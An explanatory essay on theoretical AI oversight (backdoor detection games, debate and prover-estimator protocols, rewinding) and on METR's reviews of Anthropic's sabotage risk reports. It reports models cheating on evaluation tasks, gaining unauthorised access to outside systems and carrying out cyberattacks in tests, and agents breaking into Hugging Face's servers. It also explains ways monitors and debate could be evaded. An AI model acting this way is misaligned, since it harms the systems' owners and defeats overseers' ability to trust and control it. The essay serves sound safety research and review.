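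Villa and colleagues only sketch the proof, and it appears to miss a case. Suppose the creative part suggests a helpful but harmful answer and the boring part correctly rejects it. Neither part has failed by its own standard, but the user gets an empty result, which isn't helpful. Defining φ to count an empty result as acceptable would fix the theorem, but then a system that refuses every request could get a perfect score, so the definition of φ involves the usual conflict between safety and usefulness.

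The boring part may also have to be nearly as sophisticated as the creative one. Vaikuntanathan's talk cites a 2025 proof that a model more powerful than its filters can get past them.

### Hidden triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), written at the Alignment Research Center, defines a property closer to scheming. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. The researchers study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates when it sees signs of being in training and stops when those signs are missing.

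The game concerns a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from F and a distribution over inputs.
2. The challenger draws a random input x\* from this distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
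4. The challenger tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and one input to judge. Christiano and colleagues chose this setup because earlier work showed that some backdoors are undetectable if the defender has no specific input to examine. The setup also suits a monitor that watches a model in use.

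The random trigger is essential. Suppose every function in F works like a lock with a single code. If the attacker saw x\* before choosing f, it could choose a lock that opens with x\* as f and one that opens with some other random code as f\*. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would almost always see a random lock and a random code that doesn't open it, so it could only guess which function it had.

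### Detection and learning

Without limits on computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have d = 1, because they can give either output on a single input but can't output 1 on the lower of two inputs and 0 on the higher.

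Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence the defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The same d also determines how many examples a program needs to learn a function from F.

The defender uses the suspicious function to label some random inputs, then uses those labels to predict the answer on the input it has to judge. If f\* differs from f on very few inputs, the sample will probably miss all of them, so the prediction will match f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the suspicious function's answer. With d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, the constants in the proof give a failure rate of about 0.15% once the defender makes enough predictions.

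This general method takes exponential time, but if an efficient program can learn the functions in F, the defender can use that program and also be efficient. The converse is false, because some contrived classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

If one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors noticeably better than by guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This class includes most things that a computer can calculate quickly, so a fast backdoor detector is unlikely to work for every program.

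Decision trees are more encouraging. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no questions to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and no path repeats a question. A random input reaches a given leaf more than 20 questions deep with probability at most 2^−21, so it reaches one of these deep leaves with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−21, or about one in 2,000.

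Suppose x\* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and a leaf at depth b in f\*. Every input that matches x\* on those a + b questions also gets different answers from f and f\*. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is below 2^−40, then a + b must be more than 40, so at least one of the two leaves must be more than 20 questions deep. The leaf in f is unlikely to be that deep, because the attacker chose f before the challenger drew x\*. The defender can therefore report a backdoor if the given input reaches a leaf more than 20 questions deep.

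This defence needs no learning. It examines how the function reached its answer, an approach Christiano and colleagues call mechanistic. They hope a mechanistic defence could one day spot the part of a model that detects whether the model is in training. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research problems, still calls it a central challenge to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

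Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with scheming fails because the game's trigger is random. Scheming would arise from a model's architecture and training, and it wouldn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the scheming model. The negative result doesn't transfer directly either, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in the proof, and developers can examine the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function.

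### Debate as a proof

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too long or difficult for people to check. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges the argument. The theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true.

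Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debate as two provers, A and B, who exchange messages, and a verifier who then accepts or rejects the claim. The definition has two requirements, for fixed numbers c > 1/2 > s:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and A is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
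- Soundness: if the claim is false and B is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Here, a claim is correct if a very long calculation, with human judgement at some of its steps, would confirm it. For a legal contract, an expert might judge every sentence and every way the sentences interact. Nobody would pay for such a review, but defining it gives "correct" an exact meaning.

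In the 2023 protocols, the models write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time. One model can point to a step it disputes, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a constant number of human judgements is enough, however long the argument is. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even if the dishonest side has no limit. They also used Lean to check one of their main theorems, which covers a judge whose answers are partly random.

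Debate uses a second debater because the judge is human. The classical theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover need the calculation in explicit mathematical form, and nobody can write a person's judgement as a formula. The theory therefore treats the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results fail when the calculation uses an oracle, while the original theorem about debate still holds.

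An oracle's answers are right by definition, but people make mistakes. If the errors are random, the verifier can ask several people and take the majority answer. If most people get a question wrong in the same way, asking more of them doesn't help, and a dishonest debater has a reason to steer the argument towards such questions. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an unsolved problem.

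### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. The original form of debate avoids this by recursion. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But to show which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA depends on this being infeasible. The honest debater therefore loses to an argument it knows is wrong. This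 is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in debate experiments in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's job. The prover still splits the claim into parts, but the second debater, the estimator, only gives a probability for each part. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, earning a reward if it is right. A person judges the last round.

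Suppose the prover gives ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The original claim needs all ten, so the honest estimator no longer has to find the flaw to reject it. It can say that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. To profit, the prover has to find a subclaim whose probability is clearly wrong, but any subclaim it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1.

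The theorem requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ = 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step could make failure certain.

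Suppose an argument has d levels of subclaims. An honest prover with a stable argument whose parts it can answer earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to

Pr[the prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. A developer could therefore work out the prover's accuracy from its reward. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the first term is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. If η = 0.001 and the prover averages 0.06 against such an estimator, its answers must be correct at least 94% of the time.

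The theorem's bound on the size of the estimator rises quickly with depth, because it grows with 1/η². At d = 10 the first term is at most 1/2,048, and η has to be much smaller than that. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, as many mathematical proofs would be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step.

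An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. The claim was precise enough for three other researchers to find and correct the mistake, and they became co-authors.

### Removing the honest debater

Debate assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth, which is awkward if the developer suspects that both might be scheming. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover, in two settings. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula into which a database can be converted, and the calculation can be of any kind. In the second, which is closer to human judgement, the oracle can be anything, but the calculation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

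If the prover claims a false result for a robust calculation, more than a fraction ε of the human answers in its supporting record must be false, so the verifier can check a random sample of the answers. With ε = 1%, 300 checks would miss every false answer less than 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for clean runs in a control evaluation. No such shortcut works for every calculation, because the verifier must check every answer when the result depends on each of them.

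The prover must not be able to adjust its record after seeing which answers the verifier wants to check. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) ensure this by rewinding the prover, which is an AI model on the verifier's own computer. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next one. The model can't adapt one answer to another because it has no memory of the other questions. The method needs no cryptographic assumptions, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage because AI systems are now producing results that cast doubt on some of them.

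In the experiment, the "judge" was a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The largest calculation called the judge 67 million times, but the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls across all sizes tested. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, so it would not cover an agent with access to outside storage.

### What the games take as given

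| Game | Attacker | How the attacker wins | Standard taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOracle | An outsider | The model returns a result that fails φ | φ, which defines a good result |
| Backdoor detection | Whoever changed the function | The defender misjudges the function and input it receives | f, the function without the backdoor |
| Debate | A dishonest debater | The verifier accepts a false claim or rejects a true one | The judge's answers to small questions |

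Each of these games assumes some standard of good behaviour. Debate is the closest to a game that developers could run, because people can answer small questions. Nobody can compute φ, and a developer who had f, a fully cooperative version of the model, would use f instead of the original model.

### Harm spread over many small choices

A game needs an event that counts as a win, but some harms don't come from any single event. UK AISI calls one version of this the exploitable search problem. If a task has several equally good solutions, a model can choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, an AI purchasing agent might favor the same supplier whenever two bids are equally good. A reviewer would approve each purchase, but after a thousand ties the supplier could dominate the market.

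Evaluators could write a win condition for this case, such as one supplier winning more than 60% of the ties. But they would have to think of suppliers first, and a model could have any number of other purposes. UK AISI wants a method that forces a model to choose at random with respect to every side goal it might have, and considers defining this precisely to be part of the problem. It suggests, among other things, using an arbitrary rule to restrict which solutions the model may submit. It notes that a simple rule about the text would fail, because the model could reword its preferred solution to comply.

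### Work that nobody can grade

Suppose a company asks a model for a plan to align a much more powerful system. The plan may be bad because the model is sabotaging the work or because it isn't good enough at it. In either case the company can't tell that the plan is bad, since testing it would mean building the dangerous system. "The plan was bad" is therefore a clear enough win condition in principle, but no challenger can check whether it has been met.

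Debate was designed for work that is hard to grade, but its theorems cover only questions that humans could settle with enough reflection. UK AISI points out that the prover-estimator theorems guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer, so a debate about such a problem could produce any output.

### Motives

A game that records only what a model does can't distinguish between two models that behave identically, even if one is loyal and the other is waiting for an opportunity. To state a claim about motives as a game, one would have to recast it as a claim about something inside the model, as in a mechanistic defence, or about what the model knows.

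UK AISI suggests a definition of honesty that takes the second approach. A model would count as honest if no small program that can consult the model did much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If a program did much better, then somebody with the model's own knowledge could have spotted the errors, so the model wasn't giving its best guess. This definition has the form of a security game, with a distinguisher and an advantage, and it doesn't require the answers to be correct. UK AISI offers it only as an initial guess. It also covers only what a model reports, so a model that answered every question honestly could still have goals its developers didn't intend.

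### Is subversion the main danger?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that control researchers are trying to prevent the wrong thing. Wentworth expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, not from the first AI systems powerful enough to transform research. In this view, the main job of those early systems is to help people align later ones. In Wentworth's typical disaster, a company asks an early system that isn't scheming for a solution to alignment, gets "slop" that looks fine at first glance, believes it and builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

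Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible range of estimates for the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but that most of the total risk comes from other sources. A company could win every control game and still fail because of those other risks.

Buck Shlegeris replied that these are real limitations but don't show that control should get less than, say, 20% of safety research. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was worthwhile in almost any future. He also counted getting useful research from a scheming model as a control problem, though he agreed that researchers had mostly studied concentrated catastrophes because they are simpler for technical reasons. Getting good research from a model that isn't scheming is a separate problem. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found that they mainly disagreed about how likely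 early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but that neither had argued this in depth.

One reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* illustrated the argument with made-up numbers. In the example, early systems cause a catastrophe with probability 10% and superintelligence with probability 99%, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk, survival rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98%, survival rises to 1.8%. The reader concluded both are worth funding, but on these numbers spending on alignment raises survival by 18 times as much. The comparison depends heavily on the later risk. If it were 50%, the same spending on control would raise survival from 45% to 47.5%.

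Another reader asked whether slop would be hard to notice, since developers could also test their models on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth answered that models would produce real breakthroughs in fields with such problems and slop in alignment, because training rewards whatever satisfies the evaluators, and evaluators are predictably biased when they can't check an answer. Others hoped that controlled models could work on research plans written by people instead of inventing their own, or could produce evidence of danger convincing enough to slow the race to superintelligence.

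Mark Xu gives the opposite advice to Wentworth's in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. Xu, who also worked on the backdoor paper, thinks control is much more tractable than alignment, partly because security specialists already know a lot about insider threats. Xu also expects early AI systems' help with alignment research to matter a great deal, which makes the quality of that help important.

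Tractability is a good reason to begin with control, but it also affects which dangers researchers measure. An escape is easier to define as a win condition than bad advice is, so researchers who prefer well-defined games will learn more about escapes, whether or not Wentworth is right about which risk is larger.

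## Who reviews safety arguments about AI models today, and how?

A company has to decide whether to use a new model long before anyone can establish its motives. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published written arguments about the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic's own staff and METR, the evaluator that examined the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, review these arguments. Their reviews are the closest thing AI safety has to referee reports. METR has so far accepted Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk but has often criticised the evidence for them.

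### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety cases come from industries where one failure can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that British offshore operators write a safety case for each installation. An operator has to convince the regulator that its platform is safe, which takes more than following general rules. The platform can't operate until the regulator accepts the case.

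Balesni and colleagues adapted the idea to scheming. The developer first names the outcomes it considers unacceptable, then argues that the model won't cause them in a particular setting. Suppose a developer wants a model to help with its research. It could argue that:

- the model can't scheme, because it doesn't understand its situation well enough or can't plan without its overseers noticing;
- the model couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome by scheming, even if nobody tried to stop it;
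- control measures would stop the model if it tried; or
- the model is aligned, and so is unlikely to scheme.

Tests of ability can support the claims that a model can't scheme or can't do enough harm. A control evaluation can support the claim about control measures, provided the red team is at least as good at attacking as the model. To argue that the model is aligned, the developer could show that its tests would expose a schemer before release, or that its training methods are unlikely to produce one. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues gave alignment only a supporting role, because they thought the science behind it was too immature. They also thought the leading models were close to being able to reason in the way scheming requires, so developers could not expect to rely on inability for long.

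A safety case also has to cover the time before release, because a model that works inside the company could, for example, tamper with its successor's training data before the public has used either model. Balesni and colleagues add that a complete case would need more than tests of the model and would probably have to cover the security of the model's weights and the protection of whistleblowers.

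### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic published its first full argument of this kind on 28 October 2025. It concerned Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise as practice for similar documents that Anthropic's safety policy would later require for more capable models. They knew of no other developer that had written one. They called it a "risk report" because they were estimating the current level of risk, whereas a safety case would have to argue that the risk was below a level set in advance.

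Anthropic concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It based this conclusion on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Anthropic also examined nine specific routes to disaster, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping to run on computers outside the company's control.

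Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review of the company's pilot sabotage risk report, and METR wrote an external one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small group at METR the unredacted draft of the report, with the planned redactions marked. METR later saw a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy. It could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

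METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, but could not publish the answers. The assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and that the written reasoning METR saw was the model's actual output, not a summary. As part of the checklist, METR also asked whether Anthropic was withholding anything that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities.

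Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and its claim about complex tasks, and "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims. Its main objection was that a model might not need to spell out misaligned reasoning to act on it. Opus 4 might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the alignment tests Anthropic relied on. METR still thought this unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

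METR found another gap in the sections on sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data, where Anthropic had judged the attacks too complex for the model without explaining how it measured their complexity. METR noted that even current systems might be able to carry out these attacks if a company took no precautions. It also wanted Anthropic to test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on real incidents that people had identified.

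An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the two reviews led them to substantially revise their descriptions of the threats. They write that the process also supported changes to training that should make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They did not accept every criticism, and thought that more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

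### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the original version and then a revised one dated 3 March. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time on the basis of four claims:

1. Its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
2. Its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
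3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason in secret and plan over long periods would make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts the report's overall conclusion and every claim except the third, on which its verdict is "uncertain". METR saw a draft of the internal review and the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. It asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

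METR's other major objection, besides its concern about evaluation awareness, was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools.

The system card, a document that Anthropic publishes with each new model, gave a fuller account of the survey. Three of the 16 had originally said that such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question the first time, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR couldn't tell how much without more detail about what Anthropic had asked.

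METR could compare some of Anthropic's claims with its own tests. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warns that it used different equipment and different methods for detecting cheating with the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The cheating was one reason METR suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed other problems.

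Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, so the published score probably overstated the model's skill at covert sabotage. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that skill but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. For one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to state what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, preferably as claims that a test could refute. METR published both reviews and recommends the first because it covers the original report. Readers can therefore see the problems METR found before Anthropic corrected them, which academic journals and conferences usually keep private.

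In May 2026 METR published a harsher review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR, which again saw non-public material, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had again cited a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small number of participants, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

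METR's other main objection did not depend on the survey. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI research before then, which might also be dangerous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for Anthropic's later changes but still finds the support for the conclusion inadequate.

Yet METR agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report, but more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of those fields.

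A referee of a mathematical paper can likewise reject a proof while believing the theorem. When Shoup found the gap in the argument for OAEP's security, he also found that RSA-OAEP with exponent 3 was secure for another reason, and he published a new proof that other people could check. METR, by contrast, accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because nothing had happened yet.

Outside assessments of other dangers can follow the same pattern. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 probably falls below a particular threshold for chemical and biological risk, but warns that evaluations this shallow are unlikely to be enough for more powerful models.

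### More access, more redactions

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

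The argument had also become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe if it did exist. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the models being aligned. Two years earlier, Balesni and colleagues had considered this kind of argument too immature for a central role.

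Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but confirmed that the risk was low.

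METR soon gained much better access. In October, Anthropic announced that it would let METR's researchers use its internal systems much as its own employees do (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with a review of the August report's section on automated research.

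In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expected automated research to start becoming a concern when AI doubled the pace of progress, and reported that this had not happened yet.

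Anthropic had been less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report, which said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

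In the pilot, Anthropic made fairly small redactions, which METR considered justified. METR saw more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

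Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is commercial, but it is also reasonable on safety grounds, since a public guide to faster AI research could worsen the race that many safety researchers fear. However, outsiders must then trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

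### What reviewers take on trust

METR has to accept many of a developer's statements in good faith, whereas a referee of the ElGamal proof can redo every step from the written argument. METR can run its own tests on a finished model, but it can't repeat the training that produced it. During the pilot, for example, Anthropic supplied estimates of how much more computing power it had effectively used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. These estimates helped show that the new model was not dramatically more capable, but METR could not directly verify them.

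To catch false or mistaken answers to its checklist, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and that person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers.

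METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of examples of AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided the examples were too different from the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. When the pilot ended, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Honest mistakes can mislead reviewers too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's July search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet by accident. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January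 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

The January incident is consistent with METR's point in March about weeks of public use without a major incident, because it happened during a test in which Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. But nobody at Anthropic or METR seems to have known about the incident when METR wrote its review. How reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them, and METR had advised Anthropic in the pilot review to try harder to find and document incidents.

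Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The outside review helped here before the reviewers had read anything, because Anthropic found its own mistake while preparing the evidence for them.

### Who the reviewers depend on

Anthropic has had more control over METR's reviews than an author usually has over a referee's. The two organisations have a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checks METR's reviews before publication. For the March 2026 reviews, it could also have blocked publication. METR reports that it reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic had the same veto in October and, according to Jurkovic and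 colleagues, made no redactions.

METR has said it wants to end such vetoes and let developers redact only sensitive information. Its November assessment came closer to this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed.

Reviewers can also depend on developers less formally. According to its website, METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it free access to their models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the four participating companies use internally. Each of these projects needed the developer's cooperation.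 A developer that disliked its review could decline to take part next time, and METR would then know less about that developer's models.

Internal reviewers can see more than METR, but they work for the company whose argument they are judging. Anthropic lets technical employees outside the review team read the redacted passages in some of its reports, so more people have a chance to notice a misleading statement. The August report also includes a review by Claude. Claude may be good at finding gaps in an argument, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

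The process also depends on employees who are willing to talk to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the 2024 paper about safety cases for scheming. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides.

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more specific reasons.

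The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to a letter from the three, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

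Chan's report doesn't contain enough detail to show who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and METR accepts confidentiality rules when it works with developers. But the dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is correct. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, fewer will volunteer for interviews like those METR used to check Anthropic's answers.

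### No agreed standard and no power to reject

METR had to draw up its own criteria for reviewing safety arguments, whereas referees of a security proof can compare it with an agreed definition. METR judges whether the developer has provided enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with each claim. It calls a problem "critical" only if the problem is serious enough to make it disagree significantly with the main conclusion, so a report can have several significant weaknesses in its reasoning without having a critical problem.

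The claims are often too vague to have a clear pass mark, or a win condition in the terms of a security game. In the pilot, METR asked Anthropic which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. Anthropic had run many tests, but METR objected in its March review that the company had never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would suggest that a model had dangerous goals.

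Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this problem affects the whole industry. AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, therefore thinks outside evaluators should spend less time auditing companies' claims and more time investigating the important questions directly.

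Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own opinions. This would also make it easier to judge the evaluators, and harder for companies to get away with choosing lenient ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and METR's November assessment, published about six weeks later, shows how large they can be when a developer considers the evidence valuable to its competitors.

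METR's reviews give it no power to stop Anthropic from publishing a report or using a model. By contrast, a conference can refuse to publish a paper, and Britain's regulator can refuse to accept an oil platform's safety case. METR can publish its objections, and the revisions to the pilot and Opus 4.6 reports show that Anthropic takes many of them seriously. But the objections tend to arrive after the important decisions. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR finished its March review, and METR's last review of the August report appeared almost four months after the end of the period that report covers.

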